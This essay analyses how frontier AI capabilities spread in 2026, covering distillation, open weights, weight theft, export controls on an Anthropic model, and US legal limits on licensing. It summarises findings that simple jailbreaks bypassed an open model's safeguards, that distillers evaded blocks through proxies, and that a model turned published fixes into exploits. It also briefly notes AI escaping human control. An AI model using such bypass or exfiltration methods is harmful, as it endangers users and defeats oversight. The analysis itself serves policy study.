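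A rival state may be closer than any of these figures suggest, because a developer can use its own model before it publishes the weights. Moonshot released test results for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Chinese officials could in principle have used the model while everyone else waited for the weights. American companies also have stronger models than they have released, so the gap between the two countries' best models could be larger or smaller than the gap between their released ones.

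### Four ways a capability spreads

A rival can train a similar model independently, and doing so gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Chip controls can slow a country that wants to train the next frontier model, but they do little against someone who needs only the abilities of last year's frontier models.

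Publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities much faster, because one developer's decision makes them available to everyone. It can also make those abilities cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

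Theft could remove the gap, since the thief gets the developer's best model on the day of the theft, possibly before its release. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second could send out in a little over two hours. To stretch that to six months, a company would have to limit total outgoing data to about 63 kilobytes a second, less than a video call uses. That limit is practical only for machines that do nothing but hold the weights and return short answers.

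People could also steal model weights without hacking. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. The files were not model weights, but an employee with access to weights could try the same thing. A RAND study that year counted about 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, break-ins and attacks on suppliers. A release licence protects against these methods only if it also sets security standards during development. Export law already makes it illegal to send controlled weights abroad without permission, but a spy is unlikely to comply.

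The fourth route, distillation, needs only a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. If the answers show its reasoning, the model trained on them can learn from that too.

### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say the companies bought subscriptions in bulk, used a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when an American company blocked one. The agencies accept that distillation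 is a legitimate research technique, but describe these campaigns as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

The Chinese Embassy had already rejected a similar White House accusation in April as baseless, according to Particle News' *White House accuses China of industrial-scale distillation to copy US AI models*. According to an article in Just Security, China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone, so distillation is one factor among several.

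The known volumes don't show how much distillation matters. Just Security reports that Anthropic found three of the companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. Chinese developers clearly still do most of the training themselves. But a model can learn a lot from relatively few good examples. In January 2025 DeepSeek greatly improved the reasoning of several small models with about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by its own R1 model.

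A better test would be to measure the gap between American and Chinese models after American companies improve at blocking distillation. The gap should widen within a release or two if distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, but change much less if it is one factor among several.

Controls on weights don't prevent distillation, because the copier never has the weights. Barring foreign users would mostly remove the honest ones, since the companies named in the advisory already hide who they are. Withholding a model from the public prevents outsiders from distilling it, but it also keeps everyone else from using it. Less drastically, a developer can hide the model's reasoning, limit suspicious accounts and share details of those accounts with competitors.

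### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments can't stop dangerous abilities from spreading but can use the time before they spread. She distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed level of ability. Frontier models stay expensive to build, so officials can keep track of the few companies that make them. But someone who wants to engineer smallpox needs only a model good enough for the job, and such models keep getting cheaper.

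Toner argues that controls on a fixed level of AI ability would become more intrusive as they became less effective. She compares them to controls on uranium if the amount needed for a bomb shrank every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few large plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone who owned enough soil to contain a trace of uranium. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

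Toner calls the available time an "adaptation buffer". It begins when experts can clearly see that an ability is coming and ends when the ability is widely available. Governments can lengthen it by forecasting abilities earlier or by delaying their spread. Toner favours limited delays, including the existing practice of keeping the newest models private, but objects to plans that depend on keeping an ability scarce indefinitely.

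Toner acknowledges three limits to this argument. If AI improves very fast, several dangers may arrive before anyone has dealt with the first. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Finally, the argument is about people misusing AI, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against models that escape human control.

### Six months and a 30-day review

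Suppose an American developer finishes a model on 1 January. Without a government review, it would release the model that day, and a comparable open-weight model would follow on 1 July. Under the June executive order, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners who defend critical systems get it. Suppose, then, that a 30-day review delays release to both defenders and the public until 31 January.

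If the rival is training its model independently, the review doesn't delay it, so the open model still arrives on 1 July and the defenders have lost a month. If the rival depends on distilling the public version, it also starts a month late.

| When defenders get the model | Time left if the rival trains independently | Time left if the rival distils the public version |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January, after the review | 151 days | 181 days |
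| 1 January, during the review | 181 days | 211 days |

Defenders can therefore lose a sixth of their time if a review shuts them out. Officials could avoid this by giving trusted partners the model on the first day, while government testers are still examining it.

Defenders can finish a lot of work on software in 151 days. If a flaw takes 60 days to repair and users take another 30 to install the repair, defenders must find the flaw by 2 April.

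After 1 July, repairs also become riskier, because attackers can use the open model to learn from them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Users could lose files and passwords just by visiting the attacker's web page. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed.

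Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which may still be too slow when an attack takes 12 hours to build. So the best use of the five months may be to change how software companies release fixes, for example by keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship. Unlike any single repair, this change would still help after the next model arrives.

Vaccines take far longer. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine nearly 11 months later, in December. No earlier vaccine for a new disease had been developed nearly as quickly, and making enough for the world took well over another year. Defenders facing an AI-assisted attack would probably also not know which pathogen to prepare for. Five months would not be enough, and an extra 30 days would change little.

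Governments could still finish other preparations in that time, such as buying protective masks, signing contracts for emergency vaccine production, or getting more DNA suppliers to screen their orders. For the slow work, starting early matters more than delaying one model. Toner thought in early 2025 that experts could already foresee models that would help novices make known pathogens. A government that started preparing then would have had about 20 months by December 2026, without delaying any release.

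### Open weights after publication

A government can't recall published weights, and safeguards trained into the model often do little to prevent misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but other testers have also found weak safeguards in open models. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

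Export control doesn't help either. American rules exempt published material, but removing the exemption would not delete copies already abroad. Congress could ban future publication in the United States but not in China.

In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, advised the government not to restrict open weights for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that officials collect evidence about the risks, judge it against agreed indicators, and be ready to act, including by restricting some models. This was reasonable advice in 2024, but it depends on officials noticing the danger before a developer publishes the model that creates it.

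Two years later, the White House left open models out of its voluntary review, as Dahlkamp and colleagues reported. Around the same time, Washington debated banning open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla makes open-source software and argues for open AI.

The exemption does little harm while American open models trail both the leading closed models and Chinese models. When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on Raschka's index. Blocking Ergo would have kept little from an attacker, unless it was unusually good at something dangerous that the index doesn't measure. But if an American company published an open model ahead of all others, the exemption would let it skip the review, even though open releases are the only kind that can't be reversed. A rule that covered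 open models only when they clearly exceeded every model already available for download would deal with that case and leave most open developers alone.

### Allies and Chinese models

The June directive cut off Britain, Germany and Japan along with China. European leaders met Trump and the heads of several AI companies at the G7 summit in France a few days later, but they did not discuss the directive, according to RUSI. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission proposed a package of laws and programmes to build more of Europe's own AI and computing capacity.

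RUSI sees the cut-off as encouraging such plans, but it can't have been their main cause, because the Commission had been working on its proposals since 2025 and Latin American governments had launched their own model, Latam-GPT, in February. After the directive, though, an official who had warned that Washington might one day switch off a hospital's software could cite the two models it had switched off as an example.

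Few countries can afford to build a frontier model, so most will depend on somebody else's. Critics of controls argue that this dependence benefits China. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face and that Huawei is marketing DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* warns that overemphasizing nonproliferation could weaken national security and American companies.

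The argument is plausible, but controls are only one reason to choose a Chinese model. Price is another, since Mozilla found in September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a general index and cost 60% as much. A company that wants to keep its data on its own machines would choose open weights even if American export law had never changed. The 18 days without Fable probably moved few customers permanently. The cut-off may have a greater effect on multi-year contracts, because a foreign ministry or bank has to consider how likely another one is.

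If customers do switch, the control can defeat its own purpose, because the American developer can no longer monitor them and their new model's safeguards are easier to remove. This argument is strong against controls that cover every foreigner but weak against a control on a few military buyers, whose departure would cost American companies little. China may also become a less dependable supplier, since its draft export controls would require licences for some open-source releases.

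### Whether a delay is worth having

Some people think restriction is pointless because rivals are making progress. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, that the "genie is out of the bottle". Uren was commenting on a warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that urged organisations to prepare.

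A delay can be useful even if rivals catch up, because preparation takes time. Suppose a country has 1,000 vulnerable hospitals and secures 100 a month. If a dangerous open model arrives after six months instead of five, 400 hospitals are still exposed instead of 500, so the extra month has permanently protected 100 hospitals. If nobody is securing hospitals, all 1,000 are exposed whenever the model arrives, and the delay only postpones the damage.

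The months after Mythos Preview are a real example, though people interpret them differently. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, argued in the autumn that if Mythos's weights had become public in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". Lambert expected more security incidents but not a disaster, and noted that little seemed to have changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", then overstretched emergency response teams. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it.

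GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of what would have happened in April, because by the time it arrived, defenders had spent more than four months using Mythos Preview and other strong models to look for flaws. The quiet that followed could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the head start worked. Black October is ambiguous too, because many disclosures may mean that defenders are finding flaws before attackers do. A rise in successful attacks on systems whose owners had not installed available patches would be better evidence that more time would have helped.

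A delay is easiest to defend when the model is well ahead of anything people can download, defenders already have it, and officials have said what work they expect to finish during it. In June, officials reportedly wanted time to secure the government's own systems, which is a good reason for a short delay. But they didn't publish a list of the repairs needed to end the delay, so nobody outside the government could tell whether 18 days had been enough.

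## Whether the law allows such controls and limits their abuse

In June 2026, no law required officials to say what would end the controls on Fable, and it is doubtful that any law allowed them. A sound system of control needs a statute that lets officials stop a release and rules that keep them from using that power to reward friends or punish critics.

### No statute for licensing

No US statute gives officials a general power to block the release of an AI model. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate AI in medical devices, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, can only set voluntary standards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that licensing would require a new act of Congress. They both want the government to restrict dangerous models, which makes their doubts about its existing powers somewhat more credible.

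Their main reason is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides an issue of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. The Clean Air Act let the EPA choose the "best system of emission reduction", but the Court thought that phrase too vague to support such a large change. A scheme that decided which AI models Americans could use would probably face the same test.

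The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most likely existing substitute. It lets a president require companies to fill defence orders first and to hand over information, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report large training runs. Mark and Scher argue that the Act's purpose is to secure supplies for the government, which is nearly the opposite of keeping a product off the market. An article in Just Security predicted that courts would block any permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute.

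### Export law as a substitute

Export law can produce much the same result as licensing, as it did in June, but only if a company can't tell foreign users from Americans. A company with a reliable nationality check could keep serving Americans regardless of the letter's terms.

Lawyers also disagree about whether remote use of a model is an export. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review called the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Harvard Law Review also suggests a defence that Anthropic could have tried, since export rules exempt software that is already widely available to the public. Commerce could reply that the public could use Fable but could not obtain a copy of it.

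The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for most US sanctions, may be a better fit in one respect, because sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But it bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA did not authorise President Trump's tariffs, which shows that the justices are willing to read even a national emergency statute narrowly.

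### What a court could review

People who sue a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge overturn a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for instance, the agency ignored important evidence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from that kind of review, but an exporter can still argue that the agency violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers.

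The second argument rarely works. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend export restrictions on Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, because the company was unlikely to show a clear violation of the statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

The legal arguments against the June directive would therefore have been less likely to succeed in court than their merits suggest. A judge could think that a conversation with Fable isn't an export and still rule for Commerce, because the department's reading was not plainly wrong. The major questions doctrine might help a challenger, but only three of the six justices who rejected the tariffs relied on it.

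One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government on 23 June. Legion, an American company with Canadian programmers working from Canada, said that losing Fable had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls seven days after the filing.

### Whether a model is speech

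Courts can still hear constitutional claims despite the limits on judicial review, so a developer's best argument may be that the controls violate free speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States controlled exports of strong encryption.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, but the State Department told him to get a licence. In 1996 a federal district court held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999 and found that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court later withdrew that opinion so more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never took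 place. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but does not bind other courts.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code does when it runs. The court sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules.

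Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the training code that engineers write and discuss as speech, but not a model's weights. Weights instruct a machine, and people don't read them to learn what the developer thinks. They are much like object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the *Bernstein* panel left out of its ruling.

It is also reasonable to view weights as protected speech. Researchers study weights, and some publish them so that others can check their results, as Bernstein published Snuffle for other cryptographers. A digital recording is also a long list of numbers that nobody reads, yet the First Amendment protects music. But a recording contains what the musicians chose to play, whereas a developer doesn't know most of what a model will write. The weights of a large commercial model look more like a machine than speech, though a small model that a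 university publishes with a paper is much closer to Bernstein's case.

A model's outputs have a better claim to protection, because people read them. The Supreme Court protected readers as well as speakers in 1965, when it struck down a law that required Americans to send in a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat what someone writes with a model as that person's own speech, without giving the model any rights. Working attack code is a harder case. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), another appeals court refused to protect software that issued buy and sell signals, because customers were meant to follow them mechanically, and a program that breaks into a server depends even less on anyone reading its output.

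A licensing law could survive a court challenge even if models are speech. A court would be fairly lenient if the law concerned what a model can do, such as taking over a network. If the law concerned what a model may say, the government would have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think a rule against help with biological weapons could pass, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without proof that an attack was coming. The comparison is weaker for open weights, because *Holder* involved direct work with known groups, while a published model is available to everyone.

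Mark and Scher also list four safeguards that courts have required when officials license speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. Some come from a 1965 case about film censors in Maryland. If a court treated access to Fable as speech, the June letter would have had trouble meeting any of them.

### The charge of licensing without law

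The Center for American Progress argues that the administration built a licensing system without asking Congress. It concedes that no single step did this, but says three steps did so in combination. Officials wrote standards that the public can't read, made an implicit threat by showing with Fable what could happen to an uncooperative company, and decided case by case when a model could go on sale.

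That think tank opposes Trump on most things, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation made the same charge. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order as establishing an involuntary preapproval system in practice.

The finished framework is secret. According to Axios, companies that saw it could not scan or photograph it, so they have to rely on memory.

The threat is an inference, though a reasonable one, since the head of BIS told Congress that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal". But Anthropic had already given officials a preview of the model, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The company reportedly refused a later request to withdraw Fable. The lesson for other companies was therefore to comply with later requests as well as join the review, since taking part alone would not protect them.

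The evidence of selective treatment is mixed. Commerce imposed controls on Fable but not on GPT-5.5. However, two weeks later officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which looks more like improvisation than a plan to favour OpenAI.

The think tank's worst cases are hypothetical. A president could name one party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election and exclude the other, or hold back one company's model while a competitor that the president's family had invested in released its own. Officials could also secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. Nobody has shown that any of this has happened, but outsiders would have difficulty finding out under a secret framework, which is a good reason to object before there is proof.

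### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suspicion about the June directive comes largely from an earlier dispute. In the winter of 2025–26, the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this ban had no basis in statute.

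In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that these actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and found that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. Officials wrote the memo justifying the designation one business day after Hegseth announced it. The memo called Anthropic hostile, but two days later an official who had written it emailed the company that they were "very close" to a contract.

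On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one in a separate case to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain under a different statute, a 2018 procurement law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude presented a national security risk. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic was considering further review.

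A federal judge has found that officials illegally punished Anthropic in February and March, and an appeals court has found that the Pentagon could lawfully stop using the company's products. Neither court decided whether the export directive was lawful or why the Commerce Department issued it.

The evidence justifies distrust, and therefore better safeguards, but it doesn't establish that the directive was revenge. Hegseth celebrated it, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon was right to expel Anthropic, but he didn't issue it, and the complaint that prompted it came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, described the controls as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A vindictive administration would also have had little reason to lift the controls after 18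 days.

### The government's answer

Officials have a good argument for keeping the hacking benchmark secret, since publishing it could show attackers which abilities worry the government most and let developers train for the test. They also say that participation is voluntary and that companies don't need their approval. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also says that the framework gives officials no general power to block a release, but notes that they have considerable influence through contracts, research funding and export controls.

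Officials have kept much more secret than the argument for secrecy justifies. A hacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can object. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

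### Which protections would have helped Fable?

Critics have proposed several limits on officials' discretion, some of which the FRONTIER Act includes in its emergency power. Each limit has a drawback, and some would have made much more difference in June than others.

| Protection | Cost in speed or secrecy | Likely effect on the Fable controls |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Slow to write; reveals roughly where the threshold lies | Equal treatment of similar models, perhaps by restricting them all |
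| A deadline after which release is allowed | Rushed reviews, or refusals just to stop the clock | None, since Fable was already public |
| Reasons in writing | Hours or days; might help others copy a jailbreak | An earlier start on resolving the dispute |
| Time-limited orders | Little, if officials can renew them | None, unless the limit was under 18 days |
| Court review | Officials' time, and special handling of secret evidence | Probably too slow by itself |
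| Reports to Congress | Very little, apart from the risk of leaks | Small |

Published criteria take the longest. Mark and Scher describe a normal rulemaking as up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review. That adds up to as much as 240 days, not counting drafting time. By then, people might already be able to download an equivalent of the model that prompted the rule. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this process. A sensible compromise would let the regulator publish a rule immediately and take comments afterwards.

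Court review is slower than its supporters tend to assume. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's actions within about a month of Hegseth's announcement, which is fast for a federal case, but at that pace a court would have ruled on Fable after the controls had ended. The prospect of review would still have mattered, because officials who expect to defend a decision before a judge have a reason to collect evidence first.

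Written reasons would probably have made the most difference. Lin found that the Pentagon's memo rested on a mistake Anthropic could easily have corrected. The official who wrote it thought the company could switch off or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic had no access to the models once the Pentagon had deployed them. If Commerce had described the jailbreak in its June letter, Anthropic could have begun testing it on other models the next day. Secrecy was not a great obstacle, since the Pentagon had earlier given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance.

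Courts accept that officials may have to act before giving reasons in an emergency, and a jailbreak that might spread overnight could qualify. But that urgency doesn't justify withholding reasons for 18 days. A law could let an order take effect immediately but expire after, say, 72 hours unless the company had received a written explanation, with any classified part going only to cleared staff.

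This might have restored Fable sooner if the jailbreak was the more important of the two reported reasons, because an early comparison with GPT-5.5 might have settled that dispute within days. But if officials mainly wanted time to secure their own systems, no explanation would have shortened the wait.

These protections would not have helped OpenAI much if they applied only to formal orders. The twelve-day delay to GPT-5.6 came from a request, so there was no order to explain, limit or challenge in court. The delay also ended before even a 30-day deadline would have expired. If Congress restricts only formal orders, officials will have a reason to use requests instead. Congress could require officials to record every request to delay or narrow a release and report it to the relevant committees within a few days, with the technical details in a classified annex.
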